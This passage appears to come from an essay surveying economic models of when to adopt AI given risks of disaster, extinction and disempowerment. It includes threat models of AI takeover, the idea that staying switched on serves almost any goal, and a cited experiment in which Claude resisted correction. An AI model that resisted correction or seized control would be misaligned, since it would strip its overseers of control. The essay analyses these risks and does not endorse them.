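The planner initially believes that the new technology will cause a disaster at some point with probability μ. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random date, at a rate of λ per year. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage of d times Q_N, where d differs between sectors. Some sectors can escape the damage by going back to the old technology, but each sector that has adopted the new one has a probability η of being stuck with it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the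 example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. In the main numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After twenty years without a disaster, μ falls to 8%, and after forty it falls to 3%. The planner learns only from the passage of time, because the disaster's date does not depend on how many sectors use the new technology.

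If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and d is at least 1, the planner should switch a sector to it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g0) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g)]

where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from one year of use. On the right, μλ is the chance that the disaster strikes in that year and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses: all the future output of the old technology, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. In this model, then, uncertainty about the danger justifies delay only if adoption may be irreversible.

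### The value of waiting

A smaller example shows how much waiting can be worth. It has one sector and two periods that count equally. AI would add 20 units of output per period, but there is a 15% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does 100 units of damage per period, for a net loss of 80. The sector can't undo adoption. By the second period everyone will know whether the AI is dangerous, even if nobody has used it.

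Adopting now brings a gain of 40 over the two periods if the AI is safe and a loss of 160 if it is not. The expected gain is 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 160 = 10, so a planner who had to choose now or never would adopt. A planner who can wait does better by giving up the first period's gain and adopting in the second only if the AI has turned out to be safe, for an expected gain of 0.85 × 20 = 17. Economists call the difference of 7 the option value of waiting.

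Waiting gives up 17 units of expected gains in the first period and avoids 24 units of expected losses. The two are equal when (1 − μ) × 20 = μ × 160, or μ = 11.1%. If danger is less likely than that, the planner should adopt at once.

Adoption is gradual because this limit differs between sectors. In a sector where a dangerous AI would do 60 units of damage instead of 100, waiting avoids only 0.15 × 80 = 12 units of expected loss but gives up 17 units of expected benefit. The planner therefore adopts AI there immediately but waits in the first sector. More generally, the planner starts where a disaster would do the least harm and adds other sectors as confidence that AI is safe grows.

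### A slow start, then acceleration

In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume growth of 2% with the old technology and either 2.6% or 3.8% with the new one. The two start out equally productive, the discount rate is 4%, half of all adopters cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if growth with the new technology is 2.6%, and almost 60 if it is 3.8%. The adoption rule can also be used to calculate how far adoption has progressed at any earlier date.

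| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half of sectors have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

In the first row, adoption takes 17 years to go from zero to half and only 8 more to finish. It speeds up because the expected damage is proportional to μ, the probability the planner assigns to a disaster. When μ halves, the planner is willing to risk roughly twice as much damage in a sector, so each halving brings in more sectors than the last.

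In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman show that learning tends to make adoption slow down over time, rather than accelerate, if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much damage it could do. In the abstract of the 2023 working paper, they had called optimal adoption "gradual and convex", meaning that it accelerates, but they changed this to "typically convex" in the published version.

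Another major reason for the long delays is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the first row, its lead then grows by only 0.6% a year, so for a long time society gives up very little by waiting. If the new technology started out 50% more productive, the same rule would have 12% of sectors adopt it immediately and all sectors adopt it within 29 years.

Private companies would adopt AI sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage, and they might start with the wrong sectors. Taxes that differ by sector, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, could at least partly correct this.

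### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is in the second row of the table. Adoption starts earlier when the new technology grows faster, because it soon outperforms the old one. But from about year 22 onwards, fewer sectors use it than would use a slower-growing one, and full adoption takes 16 years longer.

This happens because damage grows along with the technology's productivity. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 units. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. Delaying adoption by a year forgoes only that year's extra output, since the technology keeps improving while the planner waits. As the growth rate g approaches the discount rate, the possible loss grows without limit and adoption falls to zero.

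The two-period example works the same way. Suppose the AI's benefit triples from 20 units in the first period to 60 in the second. If the damage from a dangerous AI also triples, from 100 to 300, the net loss is 80 in the first period and 240 in the second. The planner should then adopt immediately only if the chance of danger is below 5.9%, compared with 11.1% before. But if damage stays at 100, the second period's net loss is only 40, and the limit rises to 14.3%.

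So the result depends on how damage grows. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman repeat their calculation with fixed damages and find that faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. They argue that proportional damage is the more natural assumption for AI, because misuse of a more capable system does more harm. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, where the attacker uses the same abilities that make the system productive.

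A more serious limitation is that the planner values every dollar equally. With logarithmic utility, losing a fixed share of income lowers welfare by the same amount however rich people are, so proportional damage would not get worse as the economy grew. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't accommodate Jones's 10% growth unless the planner discounts the future at more than 10% a year. Acemoglu and Lensman list the planner's risk neutrality among the simplifications that later work should relax.

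### If people learn only by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that people learn about AI's harms simply as time passes. In the model in his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this by the second period equals that share, rising from zero if no one uses AI to certainty if the whole economy does. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative "lab learning", because people could learn about the harm without using the AI.

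Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the AI. Let b be the benefit of using it for a period, d the damage if it is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With the earlier example's numbers, b = 20, d = 100 and β = 1, the limit is 33%. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 20%. If the chance of harm is between 20% and 33%, the planner expects to lose in the first period but adopts anyway, because using the AI is the only way to find out whether it is worth keeping. With lab learning, the planner would wait for the results before adopting.

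If the planner can't withdraw the AI, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is at most 11.1%, the same limit as before. Above that, Gans finds that partial adoption is best. With a 15% chance of harm, the planner should use AI in 71% of the economy, which gives an expected gain of 11 units, compared with 10 from full adoption and 5 from waiting a period and then adopting without having learned anything.

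| With a 15% chance of harm | The planner can withdraw the AI | The planner cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the danger | Adopt now: 22 | Wait: 17 |
| Only use reveals the danger | Adopt now: 22 | Adopt in 71% of the economy: 11 |

When adoption is irreversible, knowledge that comes without use is therefore worth 6 units more than knowledge that comes only through use. Gans's case for faster adoption is also much weaker in this column. An optimistic planner, one that would adopt the AI even without learning anything, adopts more slowly than it otherwise would. Only a pessimistic planner speeds up, and in this example only if the chance of harm is between 20% and about 23%. (Gans's formula would extend this range to 27%, but above about 23% the planner does better by never adopting.) Gans (2025) says in the abstract of the published version that learning by use generally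 favours faster adoption, but this holds mainly when people can reverse adoption.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they can show how people will respond to a technology over time. For instance, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess but also give them personal tuition, and a short trial might detect only the first effect. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to judge without real use.

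Acemoglu and Lensman think people could recognise many misuses gradually without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that people might learn from early use, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. So for ordinary harms, their practical recommendations differ less than their models suggest.

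### Combining the two kinds of learning

Later papers allow for both. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a company learns by scaling up a technology and also by letting time pass, and it can't scale back down. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, only that the company gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Under this policy, the regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

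A simple cap is enough because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company wants to go slower than the cap, society benefits from the slower pace too, so the regulator only has to stop it from going too fast. The proof does not establish where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because further scaling caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal.

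Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide in two stages whether to release an AI system. The regulator first chooses between releasing it immediately and testing it in a restricted setting, then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Companies face a similar choice when they buy AI. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company can wait, deploy the AI fully or pay for a small pilot. From the pilot, the company learns how to use AI in its own organisation, and it can still decide later whether to deploy fully.

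Competition can leave a company with nothing to gain from waiting, even if society would benefit from a delay. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models a race to build AI with general human-level abilities and calculates what share of the losses from ruin a company would have to bear before it would gain from waiting again.

### When the disaster is extinction

The worst disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are nearly as bad as extinction when measured in output. Their highest damage is five times a sector's yearly output, and in Jones's calibration a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption. But the planner in their model limits the loss by keeping the most vulnerable sectors on the old technology. That would not help against an AI that could kill everyone, because people would die whether or not their own sector used it. Adopting AI sector by sector therefore loses most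 of its purpose, unless the systems in the first sectors are too weak to kill everyone.

The argument for learning by use fails more completely. Early adoption is valuable in Gans's model because the planner can withdraw the AI after discovering the harm, but after extinction nobody would be left to withdraw it. Gans's paper is mainly about harms such as misinformation and job losses, and he attributes most fears of catastrophe to future systems with more general abilities. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly cites management research that treats a staged decision as a real option only if the possible loss is limited.

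People learn only a little about the risk by using an AI that may be dangerous and surviving. Suppose that the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 2%. After ten years of use without a disaster, the probability that the AI is dangerous falls only from 50% to 45%. To get this evidence, people would have accepted a 9% chance of extinction.

Early use is more informative if it produces warning signs, which are smaller, survivable failures that would be more common if the AI were lethal. In that case Gans's reasoning applies to weaker systems, and using them widely could reveal a danger in time to stop. The value of this approach depends largely on whether the failures of weak systems predict the behaviour of strong ones. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model they may not, because what people learn at a higher level of technology can change how they interpret what they saw at a lower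 one. A lack of warning signs from weak systems might therefore be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Society can also learn by testing AI before adopting it, which Jones's second model leaves out. The earlier planner, with γ = 2 and a cut-off of 4.9%, refuses an AI whose one-off risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. A test that revealed the true risk would let the planner adopt the AI if the risk were 1%, raising expected welfare from 325 to 338.3, and still refuse it if the risk were 15%. Because the two results are equally likely, an immediate test is worth half of the 13.3-unit gain, or 6.6 units, which is about as much as one extra year of life today. If the result took ten years to arrive, the test would still be worth 4.2 units.

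The same test is worth nothing to the logarithmic planner because, as in the two-period example, information has value only if it could change the decision. This planner's cut-off is 36%, so it would adopt the AI at either risk, and waiting for the result would only postpone the gains.

Real tests would be less conclusive. Bostrom models a series of tests, each of which an AI system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 15% risk usually passes any one test. With only these tests and a constant risk, the planner with γ = 2 would need seven passes in a row before the average risk fell below its cut-off. A system with the 15% risk would pass all seven about a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the system does not behave better during them.

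In Bostrom's model, safety work reduces the risk between tests, and the system's initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed launch date. For systems that were not very dangerous initially, this usually means launching within a year or two. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

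Waiting can also give safety research time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become safe over time, though more slowly if people have already scaled it up, and an adaptive speed limit remains the best policy. In Gan's model, uncertainty about how productive safety research is makes safety more expensive, because the regulator can rely only on the lowest productivity it can't rule out. One version of the plan to do safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services when productivity is just high enough for the plan to meet both the risk cap and the one-year limit. That is about three times the lowest cost at Gan's central estimate.

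## Extinction that comes later or builds up: Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In Jones's second model, people who survive the adoption of AI are safe from it forever. Growiec and Prettner drop this assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. An AI that serves people well at first might turn lethal decades later, or the danger might build up as the economy grows. In the main case of their April 2026 revision, the planner rejects AI that carries more than a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, but accepts AI that is certain to cause extinction if extinction comes at least 196 years from now.

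### Four events

The paper is about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, had described its arrival as a filter, beyond which civilisation either grows much faster or vanishes. The later paper breaks the path to these outcomes into four events, each with its own probability:

- p1: transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
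- p2: once it has arrived, it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer overrule it.
- p3: the AI that takes over is misaligned, which means that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p4: the AI that takes over is aligned at first, but nobody can correct it later.

An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. If it used more and more energy for some other purpose, it would eventually leave too little for people. The fourth event covers AI whose goals suit the world as it is but stay fixed when circumstances change. For instance, fast growth might release a pollutant that turns out to be deadly. A correctable, or "corrigible", AI would change course, but one with locked-in goals would resist correction because any new goal would interfere with the ones it already has. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's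 Claude showed this kind of resistance.

Doom can therefore come about in two ways, and its total probability is

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Setting all four probabilities at 0.5 gives the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | With all four at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, growth much as before | 1 − p1 | 50% |
| AI arrives but people stay in charge, growth somewhat faster | p1(1 − p2) | 25% |
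| Takeover by misaligned AI: doom | p1·p2·p3 | 12.5% |
| Takeover by aligned AI that nobody can correct: doom later | p1·p2(1 − p3)p4 | 6.25% |
| Takeover by aligned, correctable AI: "cornucopia" | p1·p2(1 − p3)(1 − p4) | 6.25% |

The two forms of doom add up to 18.75%, or about 19%. (Doom here includes permanent disempowerment, which the welfare calculations treat as equal to extinction.)

Nobody has surveyed experts on the four probabilities separately, so Growiec and Prettner offer only illustrative values, which show that a similar p(doom) can come with very different chances of a good outcome. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of going wrong at each of the last two steps, p(doom) is 15%. That is not far from the earlier 19%, but the chance of cornucopia is 65% instead of 6%.

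The risk that matters most for the planner's choice is the chance of doom after an AI takeover, rather than the overall p(doom). The planner compares a world in which AI has taken over with one in which it has not, so only p3 and p4 count. With all four probabilities at 0.5, the chance of doom after a takeover is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Another illustration sets the probabilities at 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to reproduce a forecast p(doom) of only 0.38%, but the chance of doom after a takeover is still 19%. Growiec and Prettner state the 0.28% limit as a limit on p(doom), but it should be compared with these larger figures.

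### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

In this scheme, growth becomes explosive only after AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner reason that output depends on tasks such as managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies. If people keep these tasks, their slow decisions hold back everything the machines do, like Jones and Tonetti's weak links. Competition also pushes people to give up control, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. An AI might also seize control, since having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI would go on improving much faster than people.

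The argument from weak links is open to doubt. Human decisions limit growth only if the economy needs more of them as it grows, and approving a plan for a thousand factories need not take a thousand times as long as approving one for a single factory. People might hand over nearly all decisions but still set the goals and keep the power to stop the machines. The argument from competition seems stronger, but it assumes that rivals can't agree on limits that bind them all.

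If people could have explosive growth while staying in charge, they could get rich without risking an AI takeover. They would still face the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse. Growiec and Prettner leave out both risks and acknowledge that the total danger from AI is therefore greater than in their analysis.

The results would change even if AI under human control brought only part of the extra growth. The scheme allows for this, but the welfare calculations assume growth of 1.75% a year, roughly the historical rate, in any world without a takeover. If AI under human control could raise growth to 10%, and a takeover would raise it to 30%, the planner in the paper's main case could get two-thirds of the gain without a takeover. The largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction from a takeover would then fall from 0.28% to 0.10%.

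### Immediate extinction

Growiec and Prettner measure the utility of consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1

This is Jones's function with a different constant. Utility is zero at C = 1 (bare subsistence), and for γ above 1 it has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). The main case has γ = 1.5, so the ceiling is 2. The published results imply that today's consumption, C0, is about 47,000 on this scale, which gives a utility of 1.991, within half a per cent of the ceiling. This is the main reason the cut-offs here are far below Jones's.

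Total welfare without a takeover is

W0 = ∫ e^(−rt) · u(C0·e^(gt)) dt

summed over all future years, with a discount rate r of 3% and growth g of 1.75%. Welfare with aligned and correctable AI, W_A, has the same formula but with growth of 30%. In the main case W0 is 66.429 and W_A is 66.615. Even a future spent entirely at the utility ceiling would be worth only 66.667.

If the only danger is immediate extinction, with probability p3, the gamble is the same as in Jones's second model, and so is the formula for the cut-off:

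p3\* = 1 − W0/W_A = 1 − 66.429/66.615 = 0.28%

(The paper gives 0.0028% in one passage, but 0.28% in its table and discussion.) With logarithmic utility, welfare is 378 without the takeover and 692 with it, and the cut-off is 45%.

Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 also raises the cut-off about 240-fold. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk given two months before the revision, still used γ = 2 as the main case and reported a cut-off of about one in 100,000. The earlier version of the paper and the revision each call their chosen value realistic, so the exact figure of 0.28% deserves little weight.

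The cut-off depends much less on growth than on curvature. With γ = 1.5, the cut-off is 0.18% if AI raises growth to 10% and 0.30% if AI raises growth to 40%. An immediate singularity would raise it only to 0.36%.

### Extinction after many good years

Suppose instead that the AI is certain to kill everyone, but only T years after it takes over. People enjoy the faster growth until then, and welfare is

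W_B(T) = ∫ e^(−rt) · u(C0·e^(g_AI·t)) dt, from now until year T

where g_AI is growth with the AI. Since utility is close to 2 throughout, ending the world in year T removes a share of about e^(−rT) from total welfare. The planner will give up at most 0.28% of that total for the sake of faster growth. At a 3% discount rate, e^(−0.03T) falls to 0.28% when T is 196 years. The 196-year limit and the 0.28% limit are therefore the same result in two forms.

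An AI that is aligned but impossible to correct might turn lethal later or might never do so. If it has a probability p4 of causing extinction in year T, and there is also an immediate risk p3, expected welfare is

W_D = (1 − p3) · [(1 − p4)·W_A + p4·W_B(T)]

Growiec and Prettner set T at 50 years and the immediate risk at 0.003%. The years after year 50 make up 22% of total welfare, so a given chance of losing them is 22% as bad as the same chance of losing everything now. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of losing everything now, which is equivalent to a 1.27% chance of losing the years after year 50 (0.28% divided by 0.22). Because the planner already faces the immediate risk, the limit for the delayed risk is slightly lower, at about 1.2%.

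The next table shows how the limits change with curvature, keeping the 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

| | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest immediate risk | any below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 20 years | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Largest risk of extinction in year 50, with a 0.003% immediate risk | any | any | 1.2% | none |

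The logarithmic planner accepts any risk of extinction in year 50 because it would accept even certain extinction if it came in year 42 or later. The planner with γ = 2 accepts no risk of extinction in year 50 because the 0.003% immediate risk is already too high.

Growiec's talk also includes a case with a 30% immediate risk of extinction and a 30% delayed risk. Growiec reports that a planner with γ = 2 would accept both risks if the delayed extinction were at least 1,785 years away. This cannot be right, whatever the delay, because the immediate risk alone removes 30% of expected welfare and faster growth adds almost nothing for this planner. The April revision replaces this case with the one in the table.

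### Danger that grows with the economy

A third possibility is that growth slowly makes the world more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner mention the release of a deadly bioweapon, the accumulation of pollutants, and psychological harm to people who have lost their purpose. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society gives up more consumption for safety as the danger rises. An AI whose goals were locked in before anyone noticed the danger might not make this trade, and the risk would then keep rising.

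Expected welfare is then

W_E = ∫ e^(−rt) · M(t) · u(C(t)) dt

where M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive in year t. In the first version of this scenario, the annual risk of extinction is

m(t) = ε · log C(t)

where ε measures how strongly the danger depends on consumption. With steady 30% growth, log C rises by 0.3 every year, so the annual risk increases by the same small amount each year without limit. Extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it closer.

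With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.00087. At that limit, the annual risk starts at about 0.9% and rises by 0.026 percentage points a year, and humanity would survive for about 52 years on average.

With γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner should never adopt the AI, though a note to their table makes an exception for values of ε too close to zero for their numerical method to detect. The limit can be approximated. For very small ε, the expected loss is about 46,000 × ε units of welfare and the gain from faster growth is 0.187 units, so the two are equal when ε is about 0.000004. At this limit, the annual risk starts at 0.004% and reaches 0.016% after a century, and humanity survives for about 1,100 years on average. "Never" is therefore too strong, since even this cautious planner accepts an AI that makes extinction certain eventually, but the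 acceptable risk is about 200 times smaller than with logarithmic utility.

In the second version, the annual risk rises with consumption only up to a ceiling, m̄:

m(t) = m̄ · (1 − e^(−ζ(C(t)−1)))

Here ζ determines how quickly the risk approaches its ceiling. With γ = 1.5 the planner accepts a ceiling of at most 0.009% a year, compared with 1.7% for logarithmic utility. The 0.009% figure follows almost directly from the 0.28% limit, because adding a constant annual risk of 0.0084% to a 3% discount rate reduces total welfare by 0.28%. The paper's figure is slightly higher than 0.0084% because the risk takes time to reach its ceiling.

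### What discounting does to future generations

The planner accepts late extinction because distant years count for little. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life 50 years from now counts 22% as much as one today, and one 200 years from now counts 0.25% as much, even if just as many people are alive then and they live just as well.

In the 196-year case, the planner gives up every human life after that date to raise the utility of people who live before it by less than half a per cent. The gain is small because their utility would be almost at its ceiling anyway. Someone who gives all generations equal weight would find this trade appalling. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that with no discounting, a future without extinction has infinite value, so the planner would reject certain extinction at any date.

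The table below shows the limits for γ = 1.5 at the four discount rates they use. The figures for delayed risk come from their paper, and the rest follow from the formulas above.

| Discount rate | Largest immediate risk | Largest risk of extinction in year 50 | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 3,570 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 613 years |
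| 3% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 196 years |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.3% | 118 years |

Discounting only modestly affects the acceptable immediate risk, but the acceptable delayed risk rises about 40-fold from the first row to the last. At a discount rate of 0.2%, extinction in 50 years is almost as bad as extinction now, because nearly all of the value comes after those 50 years.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain that a planner who gives all generations equal weight should still use a discount rate slightly above zero, because later generations may never exist. A person who cares only about their own life discounts equally for the risk of ordinary death and the risk of human extinction, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. For a society in which births replace deaths, only the risk of extinction is a reason to discount, since other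 people will be there to enjoy the future after any individual dies.

This justifies a discount rate much lower than 3%. If the annual risk of extinction from causes other than AI were 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a planner with equal weights and a constant population would also use a discount rate of 0.1%. With γ = 1.5, the largest acceptable immediate risk would then be 0.04%, and certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 7,700 years away.

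The usual discount rates come from people's behaviour. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use about 5% a year, and that an analysis of many experiments found an average of about 33% for individuals. These figures show how impatient people are about their own consumption, but they are weak evidence that the lives of people in the twenty-third century matter less. The 3% rate could also count the risk from AI twice. If people are impatient partly because they fear that AI will kill everyone, the discount rate already reflects that fear, and the model then adds the risk separately.

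The paradox in the paper's title is that people who learn that extinction is more likely have reason to care less about the distant future, and so less reason to invest in protecting it. For example, suppose extinction risk is the only reason to discount the future. At an annual risk of 1%, humanity can expect to survive another 100 years, and reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years. At an annual risk of 2%, expected survival is 50 years, and the same reduction adds only 2.6 years.

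Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will succeed in lowering the risk, because these also reduce the discount rate. In the example, a measure that halved the risk would double humanity's expected survival time at either level of risk. The paradox is therefore a weaker objection to safety research that could remove much of the risk than to measures that would reduce it only slightly.

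### Paying to remove the danger

Even if nobody can stop the development of AI, the planner can still ask how much to pay to make it safe. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner find it worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Safe AI with 30% growth is worth as much to this planner as a constant utility of 20.8 a year, so a 10% risk lowers expected utility by about 2.08 a year. Losing a share s of consumption lowers utility by −log(1 − s), which equals 2.08 when s is 87.5%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because with 30% growth people would be back at today's consumption within seven years. If the risk is instead 1% immediately and 1% in year 50, the planner would pay 25% of consumption, and with γ above 1 it would pay almost everything to avoid extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends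 far too little on AI safety. They may well be right, but their calculation gives the most that would be worth paying to remove the danger completely. It does not show how much any real research programme would reduce the danger, which Jones's model of safety spending has to assume.

### Limits that the authors concede

The most important limitation is that a single parameter, γ, determines how fast extra consumption loses value, how willing people are to accept less now for more later, and how averse they are to risk. These attitudes need not go together, since a person might save patiently for retirement and still refuse any gamble with their life. Growiec and Prettner suggest that later work use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general formula with separate parameters for risk and time.

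It is also unclear whether people's attitudes to private risks are a good guide to their attitudes to extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* cites Robson's work on evolution, which implies that people should be more averse to a danger that strikes everyone at once than to an equal danger that strikes people separately. This is because a family line can survive separate deaths through its children, but not the death of everyone. If people feel this way, a γ estimated from ordinary financial choices understates their caution about AI.

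Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner point out that the people who build AI may be unusually willing to take risks. They suggest that the results for γ of 1 or below partly reflect this. If so, those results describe what such people might choose rather than what would be best for everyone.

The model also takes growth as given and constant, so it can't show how fast an economy with dangerous AI ought to grow. The discount rate is constant too, although Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that medical progress could lower it by lengthening lives. Their results are extremely sensitive to the discount rate. If successful AI reduced it from 3% to 2.5%, as it might if the death rate fell and the birth rate stayed the same, welfare with the AI would rise from 66.6 to 79.9, and the largest acceptable immediate risk would rise from 0.28% to 17%.

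Growiec and Prettner accept that AI would be worth more risk if it reduced other dangers, for example by designing vaccines, but point out that it could also help to design pathogens. They consider the possible benefit small. They estimate that humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. They expect AI without assured alignment to shorten it to decades. This last estimate is their own judgement and is much more pessimistic than the median expert's estimate of a 10% chance of a major AI catastrophe by 2100.

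## Survival without control: adding disempowerment and permanent bad outcomes

Growiec and Prettner value permanent disempowerment at zero, the same as extinction. Jones's models leave disempowerment out. In his discussion of Jones's paper on safety spending, Lashkari asks about existential catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment, concentration of economic and political power, or the loss of fulfilment from work. People might also survive in poverty, or in conditions so bad that they would rather be dead.

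*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, which it defines as the loss of both meaningful influence and the means to regain it. The paper gives gradual disempowerment its own probability because it can happen without any disaster. All of these outcomes are forms of lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can change once it arrives.

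### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they cannot run without human participation. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments could thrive without meeting people's needs.

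Humans can lose control without any AI seizing power, because competition pushes companies to hand over decisions to AI. People stop training for jobs that machines will soon do, which makes the machines more necessary. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence the laws that might have protected workers. People could foresee this and still fail to stop it, because anyone who held back would fall behind.

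Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but the economy increasingly serves goals other than theirs and they can't redirect it. Under absolute disempowerment, which could end in extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

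Disempowerment is hard to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) proposes an index of human economic power, defined as people's share of all labour income, counting AI's work as labour. The index falls from one to zero as AI takes over the work. It would reach zero even if everyone lived well on income from machines they owned, so it can't distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment.

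*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios because they all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories, power grids and laboratories depend on working institutions. If those institutions decayed, progress might stall before people had lost control for good.

People could lose control even if growth stalls. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme case in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy. Their owners no longer need other people's work, so they have no reason to support public education, a basic income or democracy. Meanwhile, people who can't compete with AI stop learning difficult skills. Growth never takes off, and GDP might even shrink.

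### A gamble with three outcomes

Lashkari writes Jones's problem in a general form, with a separate term for welfare after a catastrophe. Jones's first model sets this term at zero. Allowing other values gives the one-off gamble three outcomes.

Let p be the chance of immediate extinction, as before, and let λ be the chance that people survive but are permanently disempowered. Their welfare is then a fraction φ of what it would have been without the AI. If φ is 1, they are no worse off than if nobody had built the AI. If φ is 0, their lives are worth no more than being dead, and if it is negative, they would be better off dead. The planner adopts the AI if

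(1 − p − λ)·U(g_AI) + λ·φ·U(g0) > U(g0)

Suppose first that there is no risk of extinction. The largest acceptable chance of disempowerment is then

λ\* = [U(g_AI) − U(g0)] / [U(g_AI) − φ·U(g0)]

The numerator is the gain if all goes well, and the denominator is the difference in welfare between prospering with the AI and being disempowered by it. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and a rise in growth from 2% to 10%, welfare is 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, a gain of 16.7. If φ is 0.5, disempowered people have a welfare of 162.5, which is 179.2 less than if they had prospered, so λ\* is 16.7/179.2, or 9.3%.

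| Welfare of the survivors | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far below zero as life without AI is above it (φ = −1) | 22% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| No better than extinction (φ = 0) | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Half of what it would have been (φ = 0.5) | 53% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
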